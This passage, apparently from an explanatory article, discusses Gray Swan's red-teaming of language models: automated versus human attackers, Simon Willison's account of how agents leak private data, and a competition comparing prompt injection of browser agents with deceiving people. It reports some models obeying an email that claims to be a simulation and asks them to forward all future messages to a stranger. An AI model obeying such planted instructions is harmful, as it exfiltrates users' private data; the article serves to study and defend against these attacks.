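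Kolter and Fredrikson addressed the same dispute in a 2026 interview with Latent Space, though they were not answering the talk. Their company, Gray Swan, now pays thousands of volunteers to attack models, so it uses the human attackers whom researchers neglect, according to the abstract. Kolter said the company's automated attacker had recently done better than people in a competition, and Fredrikson added that this held for particular tasks within a fixed time. That result is a reason to keep studying automated attacks. But the company's attacker is a language model that learned from human attackers, so its success does not show that the search methods of 2023 deserve the attention they received.

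The two sides largely agree on agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email. According to the abstract, whether an agent will give away private information it is handling is a more urgent question than whether a model will repeat its training data. Model inversion was closer to the second question. In the interview, Kolter uses the programmer Simon Willison's description of the danger, which is that an attacker can steal data through an agent that reads text from strangers, can see private information and can send that information out. Kolter and Fredrikson sell a filter that checks what an agent is about to do, so they benefit if companies accept this account, but the account does specify what an attacker needs.

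Gray Swan has also compared agents with people. In one competition, attackers tried either to trick a person with a deceptive message or to plant instructions for an agent doing the same tasks in a web browser. Skilled attackers fooled people 60 to 70 percent of the time, and people ranked fourth when compared with the models. Fredrikson was surprised that a couple of models were fooled only a handful of times, but did not conclude that they were safer than people in general. He said some leading models would still obey an email claiming that the situation was a simulation and asking them to forward all future messages to a stranger.
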